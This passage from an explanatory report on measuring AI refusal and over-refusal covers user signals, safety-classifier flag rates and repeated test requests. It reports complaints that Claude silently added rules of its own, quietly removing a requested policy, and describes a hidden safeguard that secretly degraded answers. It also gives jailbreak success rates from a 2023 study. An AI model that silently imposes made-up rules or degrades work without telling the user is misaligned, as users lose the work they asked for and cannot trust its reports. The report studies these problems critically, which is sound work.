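An update that worsens the model's judgement can therefore leave abandonment unchanged. In the constructed example at the beginning, the model refused 400 more harmless requests and 400 fewer harmful ones. Suppose each refusal lowers the chance that a user continues by 10 percentage points, whoever sent the request. The extra wrong refusals then drive away about 40 users, while about 40 others stay because the model gave them something it should have withheld. If only under-refusal had risen, abandonment would have fallen slightly, which would look like an improvement.

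Users who leave a conversation count as lost in these figures even if they open a new one and paste in the same request. In the largest set, GPT-4-Turbo from November 2023, 93% of conversations came from an internet address that had more than one conversation. In the three largest sets, both conversations came from the same address in 77% to 84% of the closely matched pairs. An operator who can link a user's conversations should check whether a refused user returns with the same request before counting that user as lost.

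### GPT-3.5 users who kept trying

With GPT-3.5 in risky WildChat traffic, users appeared to be 8.2 points more likely to continue after a refusal, but the interval runs from −5.9 to +22.2, so the data don't establish that refusals had this effect. The interval is so wide because the 29,936 conversations came from only 10,130 addresses, with the same people appearing repeatedly. If Kireyev had treated every conversation as independent, the interval would have been +6.0 to +10.3, which looks like solid evidence. An operator who counts each conversation as if it came from a different person can make the same mistake with any of these signals.

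A language model then classified what users sent after a refusal and, for comparison, after an answer. The first six rows are percentages of the messages that contained text.

| Follow-up message | After GPT-3.5 refusals | After refusals, all 13 sets | After answers, all 13 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries or rewords the request | 60.8 | 58.3 | 82.8 |
| Escalates, for example with manipulation or threats | 17.3 | 19.5 | 6.5 |
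| New topic | 8.2 | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| Complaint | 10.7 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Thanks or small talk | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Other | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Empty, as a share of all follow-ups | 41.0 | 13.0 | 0.7 |

After GPT-3.5's refusals, 78% of the messages with text retried or escalated the refused request. These people were still using the assistant because they hadn't got what they wanted, so their continued use meant persistence, not satisfaction. The same was true of the other models, where the share was about as high. (The 82.8% after answers is a different thing, since it includes ordinary requests to refine a reply.)

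GPT-3.5 stood out for its empty messages, which made up 41% of follow-ups, compared with at most 5.5% in any other set. An empty message makes the model reply again, so it works like a regenerate button. The published figures imply that about 32% of GPT-3.5 users sent a follow-up after a refusal, and that about 24% would have done so after an answer. Without the empty messages, the 32% falls to about 19%. If only messages with text were counted, refusals would therefore probably appear to reduce follow-ups rather than increase them.

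Reviewers can't judge whether a refusal was right from the fact that the user tried again. A novelist whose harmless scene the model refused to write has as much reason to retry as someone planning a crime, so reviewers have to read the request. They should also read the rest of the conversation, because the model may have answered later.

Developers have assumed the opposite, that a user who replies must have liked the last message. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested this on BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta. They trained a model to predict whether the user would reply, and used it to pick the message most likely to get a reply from 20 candidates. Human judges did not prefer the chosen messages to the ordinary ones, and more of the chosen messages were controversial (24.5%, up from 17%) or unfriendly (12.5%,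 up from 9%). The small increase in unfriendliness may be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the chatbot was provoking people into answering. When they instead selected messages likely to get joyful replies of at least five words, only 8.5% were controversial.

### What a regeneration can mean

Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, used regenerations as a quality signal early on. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, defined

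retry rate = responses regenerated at least once ÷ all responses

The researchers assumed that a regenerated response was unsatisfactory and that all others were reasonable. To use this signal, they trained models to predict what users would do, and had the chatbot send whichever candidate response scored highest. Over 30 days, they compared groups of new users whose chatbot selected responses this way with a group whose chatbot did not.

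| Selected for | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users still active after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Avoiding responses that people were likely to regenerate hardly lengthened conversations, but it brought more users back. So regenerations on this app gave some information about dissatisfaction that conversation length did not. The retention figures, 12.1% and 24.7%, each have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between them is less certain than the direction of both. None of these figures measures safety.

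Chai's definition counts a response once, however many times the user regenerates it. If users regenerate 50 out of 1,000 responses, the retry rate is 5% whether they regenerate each one once or five times. An operator who wants to notice persistent users should also count every regeneration.

People regenerate replies for reasons unrelated to the quality of the text. In *Extend*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user described regularly regenerating replies because of server errors. ChatGPT then asked whether the new response was better or worse, but the user had seen only an error message and couldn't answer. Another user, in *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, pointed out that after a network failure, people might answer this question by rating the speed rather than the content. A third, in *"Try again" option has been removed. Why?*, missed the button because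 each new attempt offered more detail and a different perspective. These individual complaints can't show how common each motive is.

Rewording a request is just as ambiguous. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that users of a creative AI assistant reworded their requests more often in its chat (44.4%) than in its gallery of search results (33.1%). Users reworded in the gallery because the results were irrelevant, but in the chat mostly because they had a usable design and wanted a change, such as a bolder font.

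Some users push back because a reply was harmful. In *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024), people who talk to AI companions described stepping out of the role-play to correct discriminatory statements. Users might regenerate such replies for the same reason, in which case regenerations would rise as the assistant became less safe, but only when the harm offends the person reading the reply.

An operator can separate some of the reasons for regenerating without judging any reply. Logs usually record errors and delays, and a classifier can mark regenerations that follow a refusal. The remaining regenerations could still reflect either disappointment or curiosity, but if only regenerations after refusals rise, the operator knows to read those conversations first.

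### Slow replies also drive users away

Harder questions can take longer to answer, so users who wait longer differ from those who don't. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) therefore looked at delays caused by congestion. If a model answered everyone else unusually slowly on a given day, its provider was probably busy, which is unrelated to what a particular user asked.

One study covered 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website that shows two models' answers side by side. Visitors asked a second question in 23% of conversations. Each doubling of the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. The estimate based on congestion was similar but less precise. Most of the drop occurred in the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 percentage points less likely to continue than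 in the fastest tenth.

Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in 4,378,514 WildChat replies, where slowing a reply by one unit on their logarithmic scale led to a drop of between 1.3 and 1.8 points. The evidence from congestion was much weaker for the first reply in a conversation, and *RAW* measures whether users continue after that reply. Irvine and colleagues deliberately delayed replies on Chai's app, and found that one extra second made conversations 3% shorter and two made them 6% shorter.

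Ordinary changes in congestion can easily hide the effect of a change in refusals on how many users leave. If wrong refusals doubled from 400 to 800 in 100,000 conversations, and each one lowered the chance of continuing by 10 percentage points, about 40 more users would leave. On compar:IA, a typical rise in congestion (one standard deviation) lowered the share of visitors who continued by 0.19 percentage points, or 190 in 100,000.

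A safety update may also change refusal rates and response times together. For example, a new filter that checks every reply before showing it could increase both, and the operator might blame the refusals for departures that the waiting caused. The bias can also go the other way, because refusals tend to be short and so usually arrive sooner than full answers, which may keep a few refused users from leaving. Operators should compare conversations with similar response times, or check whether users who got ordinary answers also started leaving more often.

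Ratings depended partly on how an answer appeared on screen. To save money, compar:IA sometimes replayed a stored answer, which filled the screen almost at once instead of appearing gradually. Chen and colleagues found that the same text won 57% of decisive votes when visitors watched a model write it and 29% when the site replayed it. Replayed answers also got 62% fewer thumbs-up and 86% more thumbs-down than fresh answers to the same request. Yet replaying an answer did not detectably change whether visitors continued, and slow answers did not detectably lose votes. An operator who started storing answers could therefore see the positivity rate fall with no change in the model or its users. A stock refusal from a filter also appears all at once, so part of the dislike it attracts may come from its delivery, though Chen and colleagues did not test refusals.

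### Users who leave because they have what they need

*TRACE* (2026), a system for finding faults in AI assistants, treats an abrupt end to a session as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction, with the same weight as a thumbs-down. That can't be right in general for a chat assistant. Chen and colleagues found that WildChat users sent another message after only 17.6% of first replies, and many of the other conversations probably ended because the answer was enough.

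Search engineers, who faced this problem first, had long treated a search without a click as a bad sign. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that a person who looks up tomorrow's weather can read it on the results page and leave. They called this good abandonment, meaning that the page met the user's need without a click or another search. They sampled abandoned Google searches from the United States, Japan and China, and judged how many a perfect results page could have satisfied. The share ranged from 19% on computers in Japan to 55% on phones in the United States. These are upper limits, since the researchers judged the searches alone and could not ask the people who made them.

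In a more recent study at Microsoft, where AI now writes answers at the top of the search results page, trained judges watched recordings of whole search sessions (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*). They rated 53% of the abandoned searches as successful, compared with 93.5% of the searches that led to a click. The sample deliberately included many difficult sessions, so these are not the rates for ordinary traffic, but they show that leaving without a click was close to uninformative about whether the search had succeeded.

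Hwang and colleagues then trained a model to tell good abandonment from bad, using signs such as scrolling, time on the page and rewording. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good cases and on bad ones, was 68% for abandoned searches, where guessing would score 50%. That is too low to detect most changes. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 abandoned conversations are failures, and a detector classifies 68% of both failures and successes correctly. It would flag 68 failures and 288 successes, or 356 conversations. If failures rose by 50%, to 150, it would flag 374, only 5% more.

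Chat assistants may be harder still, since many users read a reply without clicking or scrolling much. Session boundaries also cause errors. In the creative assistant described in *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently*, exporting a finished design from the chat started a new session, so the log counted some of the most successful users as having abandoned the chat. This inflated the recorded abandonment rate of 59.5%. Attaching an identifier to each export fixed the problem.

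Even a perfect detector of good abandonment, where users leave because they got what they wanted, would miss under-refusal. If a user left with working instructions for a poison, the detector would correctly count that as a success.

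## Anthropic's safety classifiers: reading a refusal rate in live traffic

Operators can count refusals directly instead of inferring them from what users do next. Anthropic has published several refusal rates for its safety classifiers, ranging from 44% of traffic down to 0.036%. Much of that drop is real improvement, but the figures also count different things. A low rate limits how many harmless requests a classifier can be blocking, but it doesn't measure how many harmful ones get through.

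A safety classifier is a separate model that reads the user's request and the assistant's answer and can stop the response, even partway through. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on conversations that a language model writes from a list of rules about what to allow and block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The classifier scores each exchange, and the system blocks the exchange if the score passes a threshold.

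### How Anthropic measured the rates

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a version of the classifiers that blocks information about chemical weapons. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and Pro users of Claude.ai, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers than without them, a difference of 19 conversations. Anthropic's post about the paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds that the increase was not statistically significant.

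Both rates come from the same 5,000 conversations. If Claude's replies were also the same with and without the classifiers, the classifiers could only add refusals, and even one extra refusal would prove that they had an effect. The 19 extra refusals would then suggest a true increase of about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Anthropic's error bars instead treat each rate as a separate estimate, which is suited to testing whether two unrelated samples of 5,000 could differ this much by chance. Two such samples easily could if Claude was already refusing 2% of conversations.

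Sharma and colleagues did keep the replies the same in another test, on 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. Claude itself refused 3.6% of the requests, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, nearly doubling the refusals. This increase was nine times as large as in ordinary traffic. The classifiers also wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% of those in GPQA, which is written for experts.

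The successor is more selective. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this classifier flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 during a shadow deployment, in which a classifier judges live traffic without affecting what users see. The figure counts only the classifier's own flags, not requests that Claude itself declined, so there was no comparison with an unguarded model.

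| Classifier | Rate | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | 44% | Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved version of the prototype | 1.74% | "False positives" in Claude.ai traffic |
| Chemical-weapons version, 2025 | +0.38 points | Extra refusals in 5,000 conversations |
| Previous generation, in the 2026 paper | 0.073% | Queries refused in live traffic |
| Two intermediate versions, in the 2026 paper | 0.038% and 0.036% | Queries refused in live traffic |
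| Successor, 2026 | 0.05% | Queries flagged in live traffic |

The 87% drop reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the 2026 paper, compares an increase in refusals across a sample of conversations (0.38%) with a share of individual queries in another year (0.05%). The later classifiers also covered more subjects, adding biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to chemical ones. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the previous generation.

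Even within one system, the rate depends on what counts as a flag. The successor first screens all traffic with a check of the model's internal activity that uses very little compute, and sends about 5.5% of that traffic to a stronger classifier. Counting these first warnings as flags would make the reported rate 110 times as high.

### An upper limit on wrong blocks

Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system refused. Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but calculating it does not require separating harmless queries from harmful ones, so it may include refusals of harmful queries. The figure is better understood as an upper limit on the share of all queries that were harmless and refused.

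The earlier formula for an assistant's refusal rate also works for a classifier's flags:

flag rate = *h*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *h*)*o*

As before, *h* is the share of requests that are harmful. Now *u* is the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses, and *o* is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. The first term is the share of all requests that are blocked correctly, and the second is the share blocked wrongly. Neither can be negative, so the share blocked wrongly cannot exceed the flag rate. If the classifier flags 0.05% of queries, it wrongly blocks at most 1 query in 2,000.

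This is useful because it needs no labels, but there is no similar limit on missed harmful requests. Suppose 60 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and two classifiers each flag 50.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 45 | 5 |
| Harmless, blocked | 5 | 45 |
| Harmful, missed | 15 | 55 |
| **Flag rate** | **0.05%** | **0.05%** |

Classifier A is far better, but the flag rates are identical. A classifier that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero and miss all 60.

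The flag rate also depends partly on the threshold that developers choose. Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds to catch as many harmful requests as possible while keeping wrong blocks below fixed limits on two test collections, one of them WildChat. For several of the later versions, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat. Raising the threshold reduces both wrong and correct blocks, so a falling flag rate can mean that the classifier has become more accurate or that it is letting more harmful requests through.

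The limit also applies only to the average over all traffic. If a group of users sends 0.1% of queries, wrongly blocking half of that group's queries would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall flag rate.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

An operator who watches a refusal rate from week to week needs to know which changes are too large to be chance. Suppose the operator compares *n* conversations before an update with *n* after it, the refusal rate starts at *p*, and the change to detect is *d*. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is about √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the change must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

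*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.2% (*p* = 0.02, *d* = 0.002) takes about 78,000 conversations in each period. Detecting a rise half as large would take four times as many. If Claude's refusal rate was 2%, detecting a rise of 0.38 points between two separate samples would take about 22,000 conversations in each, over four times as many as Anthropic used. The lack of statistical significance is therefore unsurprising and is poor evidence that the classifiers added no refusals.

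Changes in the rate of rare events take far more data to detect. Detecting a rise in the flag rate from 0.05% to 0.055% takes about 3.2 million queries in each period. ChatGPT receives that many within minutes, but a small company might need years to collect them. The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, so an operator whose traffic comes from a few persistent users needs more queries.

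Thumbs ratings require even more traffic because so few users give them. Suppose an update makes the assistant wrongly refuse 400 more people in every 100,000. Suppose also that 2% of users rate their conversation, and that 80% of ratings were positive before the update. If the refused users are no more likely to rate than anyone else, and all their ratings are thumbs-down, the share of positive ratings falls by 0.32 percentage points.

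| Signal | Change | Needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 2.0% to 2.4% | About 20,000 conversations |
| Positivity rate | 80% to 79.68% | 250,000 ratings, from 12.5 million conversations |

If users who were refused were five times as likely to leave a rating, the positivity rate would fall by about 1.6 points, and half a million conversations would be enough. That is still about 25 times as many as the refusal rate requires.

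A larger sample reduces only chance variation, so an operator can be certain that the refusal rate rose and still not know whether the model, the classifier or the users changed. A shadow deployment can isolate the effect of a new classifier by running the old and new versions on the same traffic, so that differences in what they flag can't come from a change in the user mix.

### Claude Fable 5: another model answers

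In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that covered a much wider range of requests than earlier ones. They screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that more than 95% of sessions in its early data had no fallback.

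This figure is not comparable to the 0.05% for the earlier classifiers, partly because it counts sessions rather than queries. If each session contains 20 queries and each query has a 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 4.9% of sessions will include at least one flagged query.

Rerouting also removes events from the refusal count. Suppose that, out of 100,000 sessions, the main model declines a request in 1,000 sessions and the classifiers flag a request in 4,000 others.

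| What happens to flagged requests | Sessions with a refusal | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| The system refuses them | 5,000 | 5.0% |
| Another model takes over and answers all but 200 | 1,200 | 1.2% |

The classifiers make the same decisions in both rows. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the launch, Fable 5 can refuse a flagged request or hand it to Opus 4.8, depending on its settings. Two companies that build on the same model could therefore report very different refusal rates for identical traffic. To avoid this, an operator should count fallbacks separately and add them to refusals when comparing periods before and after rerouting began.

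When a harmless request goes to a weaker model, the user still gets an answer, so this is not an over-refusal, but the answer may be worse. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, compares Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, the same model under looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic says that rerouting probably lowered Fable's results. In a company's logs, the same loss would look like a decline in quality, with more corrections and retries but no more refusals.

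### A low average and heavy blocking

Fable 5's average was under 5%, but rates varied widely between subjects. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic thought misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for better classifiers would delay the model for everyone else by weeks or months. Independent testers saw similar differences between benchmarks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports fallback rates that reached 100% on ProgramBench.

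Suppose biologists account for 2% of sessions and 90% of their sessions involve a fallback, compared with 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is only 2.8%. If half of the biologists stop using the model, the rate falls to 1.9%, although the classifiers are as strict as before. An operator who didn't look at biology separately might mistake the drop for progress.

Many of the wrong blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to catch some requests that it knows are probably harmless, because this "safety margin" reduces the chance of missing a dangerous one. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A high flag rate was therefore partly a result of trying to miss fewer dangerous requests, not a malfunction. Anthropic also acknowledges that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content,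 and the flag rate doesn't measure how often this happens.

The launch figure was soon out of date. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. On 7 August it announced an update that had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users with everyday questions about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

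How much an 85% cut in one category lowers the overall fallback rate depends on that category's share of fallbacks. If biology caused half of a 4% fallback rate, the overall rate would drop to 2.3%. Anthropic described the cut in August as applying to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. An operator can count fallbacks directly from the logs, but has to label the requests to find out how many were harmless.

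The September announcement has the same ambiguity on cybersecurity. It promises 60% fewer false positives and about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code. The classifier could therefore be right to allow a request in September that it was right to flag in August. Flags would fall after such a change even if the classifier were no better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

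### A safeguard that left no refusals to count

Fable 5 originally had another safeguard, which applied to people using it to develop advanced AI models. According to the model's system card, quoted in Willison (2026), users would not see this one. Fable 5 would still answer, instead of another model taking over, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by modifying the prompt. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would be affected.

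These requests would have been logged as answered normally. The model had not refused, and users were not told why an answer was poor, so any complaints would probably have been about quality.

AI researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, and programmers using the model through its API would receive a reason for each refusal. In the developer statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic says it hid the safeguard so that it could be narrower and make fewer mistakes, since users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses and it therefore has to be more robust.

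This change would raise the number of recorded fallbacks for two reasons. Requests that Anthropic had been secretly degrading would now be counted, so the company would be more honest about them without being stricter. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers, which would be a real drawback. The total alone can't show how much of the rise came from each.

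### The "sabotage" complaints of November 2026

In November some users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) traces the dispute to Pietro Schirano, who wrote that Claude tried to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, complained that Claude had quietly added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had undermined a model for estimating IQ. Others shared screenshots of the old Fable 5 system card, although Anthropic had abandoned the hidden safeguard in June.

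Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, told Schirano that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when the model replies to a user. But he said that it had limited some AI research skills while training Fable 5.2, such as work on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. He said this left the model about as capable in AI research as Opus 5.5.

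Arbus later wrote that Claude had not been trained to sabotage work, and that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", by which he meant that Claude can stick too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. He advised users to ask Claude to review and remove such rules, and said that Anthropic was working on the problem.

The complaints and replies involve several mechanisms that leave different traces.

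| What happens | What the user sees | What the operator can count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude declines | A refusal | A refusal, if the operator classifies the text |
| A classifier blocks the response | A refusal | A recorded stop |
| Another model takes over | A notice and perhaps a weaker answer | A fallback |
| A hidden safeguard limits the answer | A weaker answer | An intervention, if the operator logs it |
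| Training has limited a skill | A weaker answer | Nothing |
| Claude follows a rule of its own | Work that departs from the request | Nothing, unless someone checks the work |

Arbus's explanation fits Kozloski's case fairly well. In the exchange Kozloski published, Claude appears to agree to a policy on race, then remove it without saying so. Removing it silently is worse than openly refusing because the user may never notice. Whether Claude should have built the feature is a separate question, and some commenters were uneasy about a dating app that filters people by race and IQ.

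The reply to Schirano is partly a concession. Limiting a skill in training is not sabotage in the sense of pretending to help, but a researcher who needs that skill still gets worse work, with no notice in the conversation. Outsiders cannot tell from a poor answer whether a trained limit, overcaution or an ordinary mistake caused it. The refusal rate would not help either, because it could have stayed flat throughout November even if every complaint was accurate. Sending the model the same requests at regular intervals would be a better way to detect a lost skill.

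Users also guess at the cause when a model refuses openly. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) says Claude Sonnet 5 refused to help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history. He suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards to satisfy the US government. When he sent the same prompts in a new conversation, Sonnet 5 wrote the scenario without objecting. The single refusal was therefore weak evidence of tighter safeguards, though the second result doesn't rule them out, since a stricter model may still comply some of the time.

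## Sending the same requests again: refusal tracking without users

The signals covered so far all depend partly on who is using the assistant. An operator can remove that influence by sending the assistant a fixed list of test requests at regular intervals and recording how many it refuses. If the operator counts refusals the same way each time, any change in the rate must come from the model, its filters, its settings or chance.

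The requests have to stay exactly the same, because small differences in form can change the refusal rate. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of a group of requests containing forty digits without spaces, but 44% of requests with spaces between the same digits.

### Separating chance from change

Chance alone can make an assistant refuse a request on Monday and answer it on Tuesday. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often this happens by sending 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each. The tries differed in random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one verdict (refusal, partial answer or full answer). Verdicts varied most for copyright requests and least for self-harm requests.

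For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. At the highest temperature, a single reply matched it 90.3% of the time, and the majority of three replies matched it 94.8% of the time. Larger commercial models may be more consistent.

Suppose the operator sends each of *N* requests *k* times, and *q* is the chance that the assistant refuses a particular request. Then the standard error of the measured refusal rate is

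standard error = (1/*N*) × √(sum of *q*(1 − *q*)/*k* over all requests)

When an operator resends the same list of requests, only those the assistant sometimes refuses and sometimes answers add random noise to the refusal rate. Suppose an assistant always refuses 200 of 500 requests, always answers another 200, and refuses each of the other 100 half the time. Sending the list once on each of two dates gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 4 percentage points. Sending it ten times on each date lowers the detectable change to about 1.3 points. With a fresh random sample of 500 requests on each date, the change would have to be about 9 points, because the requests would also differ between dates. Resending the list doesn't show how the assistant treats requests outside it.

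A simpler check is to run the same version of the model twice. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to opinion-poll questions changed between its March and June versions. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%.

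Frequent testing produces false alarms. An operator who tests every week at the usual 5% significance level should expect two or three a year even if nothing changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) handles this with a sequential test, which adds up evidence over time and allows repeated checks.

The grader can also add noise. One of Larsen's models gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests at temperature zero, but the language model that graded the replies was inconsistent on 9 of those requests.

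### AI Watchman: 3,121 requests every two weeks

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a public system that tracks refusals over time. The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched these topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and saved one version of each page so that later edits would not affect the test. Each request was "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a page.

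In the summer of 2025, the system began sending these requests every two weeks to GPT-4.1 and, in both English and Chinese, to DeepSeek's chat model. The researchers added GPT-5 after its release in August. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation tool every week.

The system counted a reply as a refusal if it was an error message about blocked content or contained a phrase from that model's list, such as "I can't repeat". The researchers compiled each list by reading the replies from the model's first run.

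| System | Average share of pages refused or flagged | Pages with different results in different runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 2.4% | 2.9% |

DeepSeek refused almost the same pages in every run, including about 31% of those on sensitive Chinese topics. GPT-4.1 was much less consistent. The pages it refused in only some runs outnumbered those it refused in an average run, so a single run is a poor guide to which pages it will refuse.

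The lower rate for GPT-5 agrees with OpenAI's announcement that the model would refuse less. However, 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the length of the page as the reason, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Excluding these refusals, both models refused roughly 1.2% of pages. It is doubtful that length was the real reason, since GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of pages longer than one it had called too long. Even so, the drop is weak evidence about how the models treat sensitive subjects.

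The count also excludes replies that did not openly refuse but still failed to repeat the text. GPT-5 often offered a summary or a version with passages removed, and DeepSeek replaced a text about Taiwan with the Chinese government's position. Some of the drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may therefore come from GPT-5 deflecting requests rather than complying with them.

AI Watchman also found increases that OpenAI had not announced.

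| Model and subject | Date in 2025 | Share of pages refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Israel's global image | 18 August to 1 September | From 20% to 60% |
| GPT-5, abortion | Week of 2 September | From 0% to 20% |
| GPT-4.1, abortion | Week of 8 September | Up to 30% |

These percentages come from very few pages. GPT-5's 20% represents two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". With five series and 52 categories to watch, some category will probably jump by chance.

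Dai and colleagues therefore sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It openly refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and "Abortion" 88 times, and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated comparison page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs.

They concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased. The repeats support this, but all of them were run after the apparent change. If GPT-4.1 had always refused "Abortion" 88% of the time, the chance of two earlier runs in a row without an open refusal would have been only about 1%. For "Anti-abortion movements", the same calculation gives about 6%. A hundred repeats from before the change would have been better evidence.

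The cause is unknown. Dai and colleagues point out that Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion pills that week, but they call any connection speculation.

To look for silent changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 APIs every hour and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible first words of its reply (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, but none in the 19 OpenAI APIs. They were querying GPT-4.1 in August 2025, so a general retraining of that model is less likely, but their results don't rule out a very small update or a safeguard that only certain subjects trigger.

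Their method is also far cheaper, at about 14 cents a year for one service at GPT-4.1's prices. Dai and colleagues estimate that running AI Watchman weekly on all its models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and that repeating every request to measure random variation could multiply the cost by a hundred. An operator could use the cheap test to detect changes and run the refusal test, with repeats, when it finds one. But the operator would still need to run the refusal test on a schedule, since the cheap test may miss a change that affects only a few subjects.

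### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 2023

The best-known early use of a fixed set of requests was the 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. OpenAI offered the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 at the same time, so the researchers could send the same requests to both versions of each model. These included 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. The researchers labelled every reply by hand, then repeated the test with a popular jailbreak that told the model to play an amoral chatbot.

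| Questions answered directly | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4 with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

Under-refusal fell sharply in GPT-4. It may have risen in GPT-3.5, but the evidence for that is a net change of six questions. GPT-4's average reply to these questions also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining its refusals. Since people dislike unexplained refusals, ratings of GPT-4's refusals could have fallen even as it became safer.

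The study attracted wide attention because it also reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers and writing code that runs. OpenAI conceded in July 2023 that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

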